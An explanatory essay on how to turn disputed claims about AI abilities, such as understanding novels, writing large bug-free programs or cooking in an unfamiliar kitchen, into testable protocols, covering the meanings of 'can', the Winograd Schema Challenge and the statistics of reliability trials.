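# How to test open-ended claims about what AI can do: understanding films and novels, writing large programs, cooking

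## The claims in dispute and what a test of them contains

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do some kind of task. Some of these claims are easy to check. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether a program has beaten the world champion. Other claims use everyday terms that are harder to pin down. People disagree about whether an AI system can explain why a film's characters act as they do, answer questions about a new novel, write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, or cook in a kitchen it has never seen. Everyone understands these claims only roughly, so two people can watch the same demonstration and each conclude that they were right all along.

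None of the four claims was far-fetched by late 2026. AI systems could often finish software projects that would take people months or years, provided the result was easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed a humanoid robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, with the GPT Astra model directing it and no training for that room.

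### Where the claims come from

The cooking claim goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told a Brazilian technology magazine in 2007 that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". (Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length in order to argue with it.) Wozniak was making a prediction, not proposing a test. He explained a few sentences later that the robot has to enter a house, go the wrong way, turn back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be the coffee machine. Taken literally, the prediction was a poor one, since machines that dispense coffee are ordinary.

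Two years later J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test that could be run, at a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes his "Wozniak Test". A robot knocks at the door of a typical house or apartment, explains itself to the householder, goes in once the householder agrees, finds the kitchen and the coffee things, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically, and the householder must have no connection with the team behind the robot. Hall guessed that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could pass in the vast majority of houses.

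Adams, Arel, Hall and colleagues (2012) reprinted the test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They also warned more generally that if researchers don't specify the system, the task and the environment well, they may produce a convincing demonstration that is hard to repeat or compare with anything else.

The coffee test shows how easily the terms can change. Hall wrote of a "typical" house. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* sets the same test in "any randomly-chosen home". Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup. These are very different tests, because a robot could practise in Wozniak's house for a month, pass there, and fail everywhere else.

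The film claim has a separate origin, in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's response to a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. In June 2014 the chatbot, posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa, fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In a radio interview on WKNO FM (2014), Marcus dismissed the contest as "kind of a gullibility test", because a machine can do well in it by dodging questions. In The New Yorker, Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge" instead, which would show the machine "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and then quiz it on what happened and why. One sample question was why Walter White, in the series *Breaking Bad*, considered having another character killed. Marcus repeated it in *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 article for Scientific American. New material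 was part of the idea from the start, and in Vice's *Forget the Turing Test, We Need a Turing Championship*, Marcus already talks about films and books that nobody has yet summarised on the web.

Both threads meet in 2022. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had said that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered a $100,000 bet and listed five things that AI would still not be able to do in 2029:

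- watch a film and tell accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation, the key being "going beyond the literal text";
- work as a "competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen";
- reliably construct "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert, where gluing together existing libraries doesn't count;
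- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus credited Wozniak for the third item and the 2014 challenge for the first. The list adapted one that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. (In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do it, since three separate ones would not count as general.)

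Musk didn't reply, but others joined in, and the wording of the claims began to change within days. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, put the same five claims to the readers of Fortune. The arbitrary kitchen was now "any old random kitchen". The system now had to go beyond the literal text of a novel and also "show a real understanding of the material". These changes matter for a test. An examiner can check whether a system goes beyond the literal text by asking a question whose answer the novel never states outright, but requiring "real understanding" brings back the disputed word.

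In 2024 Marcus wrote a longer list of things he predicted AI would not do by the end of 2025, and reduced the kitchen task to making a cup of coffee or a breakfast. On 30 December 2024, he agreed on a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They bet on whether AI would manage eight of the ten by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they left out all physical tasks, including cooking, partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

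The code claim went into the new list unchanged. The film claim became much more detailed. The film must be a mainstream one that the system has not seen, the system may not read reviews, and it must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the story without spoilers or inventions. For novels, the system must now go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", which at least hints that ordinary readers' understanding is the standard. Ten years of argument improved the wording, but it still falls well short of a test.

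### Why they are hard to settle

These claims are hard to test partly because they cover far more cases than anyone could try. The task population of a claim is the whole range of cases it covers, such as all mainstream films or all ordinary kitchens, including those not yet built. A test can only sample it. Marcus told The Next Web (*Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022) that general-purpose robots are in many ways harder than driverless taxis "because the variety of human experience is so vast". According to the letter to Musk, AI systems can look better than they are when tested on everyday situations, because they learn from many examples of those and very few of odd ones. If that is right, ten tidy modern kitchens would be a misleading sample even if the robot did well in every one.

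Success also comes in degrees. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a set of 19 software tasks, each of which the set's makers estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. An optimist who cites the 14 and a sceptic who cites the four can disagree about whether the model can do these tasks without either getting the facts wrong. A single piece of work can also succeed only in part. A summary of a film can have the plot right and one character's motive wrong, and a 10,000-line program can run well for a year with a bug in a function that hardly anyone uses.

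Another difficulty is that tests of open-ended claims have no answer key. Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, are easy to mark because each has one right answer. If a trophy won't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy. When four systems attempted 60 of these puzzles in 2016, the best got 58 percent and researchers had set the pass mark at 90, so all four had clearly failed. *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) describes a harder case, in which a program reads a newly released spy thriller and is asked why the hero flew to Moscow and whether the CIA director was good or evil. Nobody has written down the answers, and readers may not agree about the director.

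Paritosh and Marcus proposed to produce the key with a game for three people. A reader and a judge have access to the story, but a guesser does not. In each round, either the reader or the guesser asks a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell which answer is the reader's. The question and answers are then written on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser gradually learns the story. When the judge can no longer do better than chance, the whiteboard holds more or less everything a person needs to pass for someone who has read the story, and its contents become raw material for the test.

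It's a clever way to find out which questions matter, because it doesn't leave the choice to one examiner's taste. It helps less with marking, since a system's answer to an open question will seldom match the reader's word for word, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. More than a decade after the original challenge, Marcus conceded in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that nobody had ever fully implemented it, that people might have to score the answers by hand, and that the whole effort might cost $25 million or $50 million.

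### The six parts of a capability claim

To make such a claim testable, one has to specify six things: the system that is to do the task, the population of tasks, the conditions under which the system works, the standard that a single attempt must meet, the rate at which attempts must meet it, and the date. The table does this for the cooking claim, with Hall's coffee test beside it for comparison.

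| Part | Coffee test (2009) | Cooking claim (2022) | Still open in the cooking claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A robot | "AI" | Any robot at all, or one that people can buy? May it be a machine for cooking and nothing else? |
| Task population | Typical houses and apartments | "An arbitrary kitchen" | Homes only, or also restaurants and boats? In which countries? Which dishes? |
| Conditions | The householder is a stranger to the team; the robot may ask questions but gets no physical help | Blank | Time limit, ingredients, practice beforehand, a human operator at a distance |
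| Standard of success | Coffee to the householder's taste, in another room | "Competent cook" | As good as a parent on a weekday, or as a paid cook? Who tastes the food? Do broken plates matter? |
| Rate of success | Blank | Blank | Every kitchen, or nine in ten? |
| Date | Blank | 2029 | Almost nothing |

Marcus gave a date, partly specified the system, the population and the standard, and did not specify the conditions or the rate. Hall was not making a prediction and gave no date, but was more specific about the conditions.

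The cooking claim doesn't specify a success rate, and the word "arbitrary" makes this omission worse because it has two readings. To a mathematician, a claim about an arbitrary kitchen covers every kitchen, so a single failure refutes it. In everyday speech, an arbitrary kitchen is one picked at random, and a robot that copes with most such kitchens has done what people wanted. (Marcus and Brundage had the same problem with the word in their task about proofs, and later replaced it with a fixed number of papers.) The cooking claim also lacks the word "reliably", which Marcus used elsewhere on the 2022 list and which at least implies some success rate.

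Recent demonstrations fall into these gaps. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a video that the company's founder posted in December 2026. It shows one of the company's humanoids making him a burger in one continuous take, played at four times normal speed. That is one dish on one occasion, made for the company's owner. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household robot in Wuhan that responded to a request for breakfast by fetching bread and heating fried chicken in a microwave. Many people would accept that as breakfast, but whether it counts as cooking is debatable. *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (China Daily, 2026) describes a machine in Changsha that makes a plate of chili fried pork in just over two minutes. That is certainly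 cooking, but the machine stays in its own workplace and never has to work in an arbitrary kitchen.

Adcock (2026), of the robot maker Figure, came closest to sampling from a population of tasks, posting four hours of video of a robot doing household tasks in 30 rented homes without new training. But Figure rented the homes itself, and someone who doubts the result will want to know how it chose them.

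Now suppose that two people who disagree about the cooking claim sit down and fill in the blanks. They settle on one model of robot and on 30 home kitchens, which an outsider will draw by lot from a city's rental listings. The robot gets the groceries, 90 minutes and no human help, and cooks one of five dishes, again by lot. Three people who don't know what cooked the meal will taste it, and the robot passes if they accept the meal in at least 27 of the 30 kitchens. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

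They have written a protocol, which is the procedure of a test, including its material, conditions, number of trials, grading and pass mark. The tasters are the graders, meaning they mark the results. In other tests the grader may be an answer key, a test program or another AI model. The pass mark is the result at which the claim counts as shown, here 27 kitchens out of 30. The two must set it before the first trial, because afterwards each will know which number suits them.

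If they also have money on the outcome, they need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide a bet or a forecasting question for one side. These overlap with a protocol but have to cover more. Renting 30 kitchens costs money, so perhaps nobody will have done it by the end of 2029. The protocol would then give no result, but the two would still need to know who pays.

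## What it means to say that a system can do a task

The two people with the kitchens asked for 27 good meals out of 30, so they took "can cook" to mean that the robot cooks reliably. People use "can" in at least three other ways, and evidence for one meaning may be useless for another. Here are the four meanings, applied to the claim that an AI system can answer questions about a new novel.

| What "can" means | What would show it | What would count against it |
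|---|---|---|
| The system has done it once | One real success | Next to nothing, since there may be a success that nobody recorded |
| The system does it reliably | A high success rate on a fair sample of novels | A low success rate on such a sample |
| The system would do it if someone spent a stated sum on getting it to | A success at or below that sum | A competent team spends the whole sum and fails |
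| The system does it by the ability the speaker had in mind, here by following the story | Success that survives after the examiner closes off shortcuts | Success that vanishes after the examiner does so |

The optimist and the sceptic quoted different figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and both were right. The optimist's figure showed what the model had done at least once, while the sceptic's showed what it did reliably.

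### One success and one failure

A single success proves that a system has done the task once, but a single failure refutes none of the four readings unless the claim was that the system never fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons why a language model may miss a question: its output varies from run to run, the wording is ambiguous, or the marking program misreads the answer. Many failures across a fair sample are stronger evidence against a claim that the system can do the task.

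To say that a system has done a task once is a very weak claim. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores the question and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a fine essay on a novel, but nobody would say that it can write one. Real systems are much better than that, but repeated attempts also raise their chance of succeeding at least once. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and its makers may post only a video of a successful attempt.

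*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines what a model can do by the probability *P(q)* that it solves a task *q* within a fixed amount of computation. If *P(q)* is below a tiny threshold ε, the model in effect never solves the task. If *P(q)* is above a higher threshold δ, the model solves it reliably. In between, success depends largely on luck. The definition allows δ to be any number up to 1, so a claim that a model solves a task "reliably" is incomplete without a success rate.

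### Paying for a better result

The reading that includes a sum of money is needed because AI systems often do better when someone puts effort into prompts, tools and tuning to get their best performance. This effort is called elicitation. Sometimes very little is needed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the something "were too big". After a few rounds of internal computation, the model favoured "jars". With more rounds, it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

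Nobody can refute a claim that a system can do a task unless the claim states a budget, because its defender can always say that more money or patience would have worked. Failure within a stated budget is evidence against the claim, but it isn't conclusive, since the team may have spent the money badly.

A claim about what an AI can do is incomplete without a budget, as a recent software experiment shows. On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds AI tests, Tom Adamczewski discussed Nicholas Carlini's attempt to have Anthropic's AI write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall. Adamczewski wasn't sure whether Carlini was following a gut feeling or didn't want to spend more than $20,000 on computing. Either way, the experiment shows only what the AI managed before Carlini stopped, not what it would have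 managed with twice the money.

Testers also have to decide where eliciting an ability ends and teaching it begins. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model, meaning a finished model trained further on chosen examples, as strictly a new model. But if the fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, they count that as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. This scale has no cut-off, so the people who write the test protocol have to choose one.

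### Performance and competence

The hardest of these questions is whether a system has the intended ability. Much of the discussion goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on some occasion. For example, an English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

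Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this to machines. He starts from the premise that creatures often know more than they show, because memory, attention or muscles limit what they can do. People and machines face different obstacles, so a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself establish a difference in knowledge, and a fair comparison has to allow for the obstacles first. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

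Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they do seem to expect things to fall. Allowing for obstacles can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so the people who raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky taught him sign language to test whether this was the only obstacle. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

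Firestone gives a machine example of each kind. Image-recognition networks labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they had to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. But networks of that period could hardly learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. Firestone found no obstacle that would explain the networks' failure, and concluded that the difference between them and people was probably real.

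An enthusiast could excuse any failure by blaming something other than a lack of ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore requires the excuse to explain the failure better than a lack of the ability would. Its example is the word "strawberry", which a language model may receive as the three chunks "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then has no direct access to the letters, so getting them wrong is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that researchers forgive people's slips while expecting near-perfect scores from machines.

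Some excuses for failure can be tested. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute about puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters. Language models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a tool. If that is right, a model with a counting tool should do well with the scrambled alphabet too, and if it doesn't, the excuse fails.

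(For many practical purposes none of this matters. A robot that knows how to make an omelette but can't hold the pan has not made dinner.)

### Succeeding for the right reason

Performance can also make a system seem more capable than it is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a traveller, Maha, who may be finding her way with a map or merely following a rule about right turns. Nobody could tell which from watching her on her usual route, but blocking one of the streets would reveal the difference, because the rule would stop working.

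Building on this idea, Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". It counts as trying, even without a will or a mind, if the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. An examiner can check this by changing the question in a way that matters, which should change the answer, and by rewording it without changing the meaning, which should not.

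Suppose someone tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34. The reply is correct, but the model would also reply "57" to 24 plus 34, so it wasn't adding. Harding and Sharadin would exclude such answers and score the rest, though they warn that if few answers remain, there is little evidence.

The main objection to defining "can do" as "would succeed if it tried" is that someone may be unable to try something even though they would succeed if they did. Philosophers associate this old objection with Lehrer and Chisholm, and *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) tries to explain why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to write any. Most people would say that the model can't write hate speech, yet "it would if it tried" still seems true. As a possible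 fix, they suggest requiring that some action the model is actually likely to take would lead to success.

They concede another limit, which matters more for films and novels. Their check covers only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish "genuine" understanding from something that behaves identically under all conditions. Two people with money at stake can probably accept this. If "real understanding" makes no difference to any answer the system could give, no test of answers can show whether the system has it, so the two people should leave the phrase out of their terms.

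A system can do a task for the right reason without doing it the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf compare a system that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours. Only the second can handle new sums, and they see no reason to deny that it can add. They argue that a system should not have to resemble human thought to pass. One might object that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example we have, but Millière and Rathkopf treat it as a reasonable place to start looking.

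### From a score to a claim

A score measures how one system did on one set of questions. Its validity is the degree to which it supports a particular claim, so the same score can support one claim well and another hardly at all. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adopts the view, from educational testing, that no test is valid in itself.

Suppose a system answers 90 percent of the questions about 20 new novels. To get from there to "AI understands novels", somebody has to argue that the graders marked correctly, that the system would do as well on other novels, that nobody could answer such questions without understanding the book, and that the result holds for the version people will actually use. Each step needs its own evidence. Asking more questions of the same type may not help, because "understands novels" and "is good at the questions examiners like to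 ask" can fit all the results equally well. (Reynolds borrows this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.)

Reynolds adds that each step may be sound but not connect to the next, because two studies can use the same words for different things. A study of a model that answers legal questions from supplied texts and a study of memos that lawyers have checked are both about "legal work", but we may learn nothing about the second from the first. Companies relied on an unsupported step when they advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. Magesh and colleagues later found invented content in the answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

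AI researchers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half had either a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and that slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is named after.

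Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on the podcast that, barring outright cheating, a high score shows that the system can do tasks like the ones in the benchmark. Adamczewski replied that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. He had expected AI that could answer very hard science questions to change the economy far more than it did.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

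The pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas are a good example of an argument from score to claim that looked sound and wasn't. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them around 2010 as a better test than Turing's. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell the story from the designers' side. (Marcus is one of the colleagues.)

In the original example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Every puzzle has two versions like this, and the examiner picks one at random. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, will be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 percent on average. People score about 95 percent. The rules also exclude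 puzzles that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

The designers reasoned that people solve these puzzles with common sense and that simple tricks don't work, so a machine that solved them would have common sense too. Several colleagues doubted this reasoning from the start. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for this one type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, a researcher asked the designers whether a program's success would, on its own, convince them that the program was intelligent.

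For some years, AI systems did poorly on the puzzles. The 2016 contest gave them only a qualifying set of pronoun questions from books and magazines, and every system failed. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the main collection, 57.1 percent, to 2018. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 percent that November. Both teams used language models that had learned from very large amounts of text, and fine-tuned them on puzzles of the same kind.

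Kocijan and colleagues accept that AI systems have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge but deny that this showed common sense, for several reasons. About one in seven of the 273 standard sentences turned out to be solvable by word association. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for that choice. When Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and the training conditions, scores dropped significantly. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use its information about trophies and suitcases only to resolve pronouns.

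The sceptics who helped to set the test have a fair defence for disowning it after a machine passed, because critics had predicted the outcome and the later experiments bear them out. Disowning it still makes them look like bad losers. They also blame themselves for assuming that a machine must do a task the same way people do.

But a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails, and the 2019 scores don't show that those systems lacked common sense. Burnham thinks the scores were a real sign that computers could by then handle language flexibly, while Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much effect if progress had stopped there. The designers' 2022 remark that language models often talk nonsense is a poor guide to models in late 2026.

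Kocijan and colleagues concluded that future tests may have to be harder to mark. They suggested asking open-ended questions about a long document, which is very close to the task in the claim about understanding novels.

### Three awkward cases

A system that has never seen the text of *Bleak House* but was trained on study guides to it may answer questions about the novel reliably. That is adequate for a student who asks only about the classics. But if saying that the system understands novels means that it can read one and follow it, these answers are no evidence for the claim. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) warns that a model may repeat commentary on a famous work from its training, and recommends less familiar books. This problem is a form of contamination, the presence of test material or discussion of it in a system's training data. An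 examiner could also edit a chapter so that a different character commits the murder, and see whether the system's answer changes.

Suppose the system secretly sends each question to a person in an office, who reads the book and replies. The answers are excellent, even for new novels, and they stay correct through every variation the examiner tries. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses that very different systems can produce the same outputs. In this case the answers alone may never reveal the person, so someone has to inspect the system or cut its connection to find out.

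Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the system. By that rule, a person who is always on duty would be part of it. The person and the AI together can answer the questions, but they aren't what people in the dispute meant by an AI system, so the terms of the test must state that this combination doesn't count.

A robot that can make omelettes in any kitchen, but nothing else, has a real ability. It isn't a competent cook, because a competent cook can make more dishes than that. Narrowness should worry an examiner when nobody can see it. In the 2016 pronoun contest, most of the teams had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples required, and those programs did no better than chance on new examples.

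### What the protocol has to state

A protocol should therefore list the tools the system may use and name who will check that it uses only those. One side may take internet access, a calculator, other AI models or human helpers for granted, while the other may regard them as cheating.

Anyone who claims that a system can do a task should state how far its builders may tailor it to the test, and when they must stop. It is safest if they stop before anyone selects the films, novels or kitchens for the test. But forbidding all preparation would also be unfair. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at complicated grammar, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Harding and Sharadin would go further and give each system the prompts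 that suit it best, since wording that helps one model may hinder another.

The budget should have a set amount and a list of what it covers, such as computing, engineers' wages and equipment. Someone who wants the system to pass should probably spend the money, with a sceptic watching, because a sceptic has little reason to work hard at getting a good result.

The protocol must fix the number of attempts at each task and what voids an attempt, such as a power cut. Someone must log every attempt, including those the team abandons. If the system gets five tries at a question about a novel, the protocol must also specify who chooses the answer that counts. If a person who knows the novel picks the best of the five, the result shows that the system can produce a good answer, but if the system has to choose, it must also recognise one.

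## How many trials it takes to show reliability

The number of trials needed to show that a system does a task reliably depends on what failure rate is low enough and how much confidence the result should give. The confidence level matters because a system that fails often can still pass a test by luck. A robot that ruins one meal in ten will cook 20 good ones in a row about 12 percent of the time.

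Researchers often don't account for luck at all. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Many tests also give the system only one attempt at each task, so they can't show whether it always fails at certain tasks or occasionally fails at all of them. For example, a robot that always fails at soufflés but succeeds at everything else might score 90 percent, and so might a robot that fails at any dish one time in ten. The difference matters to users because only the first robot's owner can avoid the failures by not ordering soufflés.

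In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times to measure how consistently AI agents succeed or fail. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time gets all five runs right in only 17 percent of cases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, says such an agent is not reliable. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

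### What a clean run shows

Suppose a robot cooks *n* dishes and spoils none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how bad the robot could still be, one looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. A robot with any higher rate would have had less than a one in 20 chance of getting through every trial without a failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, but replace 0.05 with whatever risk of error the researchers accept.

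The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have operated on whole series of patients without a death or complication.

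Nobody can establish that a program is bug-free by running it. Even a billion runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of three in a billion.

Metaculus has a question about the cooking claim, reproduced in Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. Among other things, the robot must cook at least 20 dishes in at least three unfamiliar kitchens, with a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. One failure in 20 is already 5 percent, so a robot that cooks only 20 dishes can't fail at any. Even then, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate under 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 dishes without a failure.

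A good robot can also fail the 20-dish test. A robot that fails one time in a hundred, which meets the requirement, has an 18 percent chance of spoiling at least one of the 20 dishes. A test with 299 dishes and no failures allowed is even harder to pass. A robot that fails once in a thousand dishes, ten times better than required, passes only 74 percent of the time. If the examiners allow one failure, they need 473 dishes to show the same reliability, but that robot's chance of passing rises to 92 percent.

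The table gives the number of trials needed at 95 percent confidence.

| Failures allowed | To show a rate under 10% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

Accepting less confidence saves some work. At 90 percent confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 clean trials for a 5 percent limit, instead of 59.

The same calculation applies to the bet between Marcus and Brundage, where a system that converts mathematical proofs into checkable form must succeed on 20 papers out of 20. A system that can convert 95 percent of such papers has only a 36 percent chance of passing, and it would need a true success rate of 96.6 percent to have an even chance. Yet a system that passes could still have a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

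The two people who agreed on 27 good meals in 30 kitchens chose a more lenient rule. A robot with a true failure rate of 10 percent would pass 65 percent of the time. But a robot that passes with three failures, the most allowed, could have a true failure rate as high as 24 percent.

### Error bars and best guesses

The usual formula for an error bar is unreliable in small tests. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, divides by the number of trials and takes the square root, so a perfect score gets an error bar of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening in a test with 20 questions. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one, which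 starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the results. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Even 100 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had an expert check 100 decisions by an AI system that settles forecasting questions. The expert found four errors, from which the researchers inferred a true error rate between 1.6 and 9.8 percent.

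The upper limit of 14 percent is also much higher than a best guess would be. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 20 dishes without a failure is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use what they already know about the rate, because deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. That seems right for someone deciding whether to buy the robot. It's less helpful to two people in a dispute, since they disagree about what to believe about the robot in the first place. A limit that doesn't depend on either one's opinion is more useful to them.

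### Trials that resemble each other

These calculations all assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Trials in the same kitchen aren't independent, because a robot that can't light the gas hob will fail at every dish that needs one. A system that confuses two characters in a film will get several questions wrong for the same reason, and a thousand tests of one program all run on the same code. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers a related problem in road tests of self-driving cars, where confidence in the result depends on whether failures occur one after another.

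Statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, to account for similar results within groups of trials. Here *m* is the number of trials in each group, and *r* measures how alike the results within a group are. The value of *r* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all trials in a group always turn out the same. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

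For example, suppose a system correctly answers 30 questions about each of ten new novels. If those 300 answers were independent, they would show a failure rate of 1 percent or less. But if *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and the answers are worth only about 19 independent ones. They leave a failure rate of about 14 percent open, much like the 20 dishes. If the examiners had asked three questions about each of 100 novels instead, the design effect would have been 2, and the limit about 2 percent. (These limits are rough, because the formula describes the error in an average score, not the chance of a clean run.)

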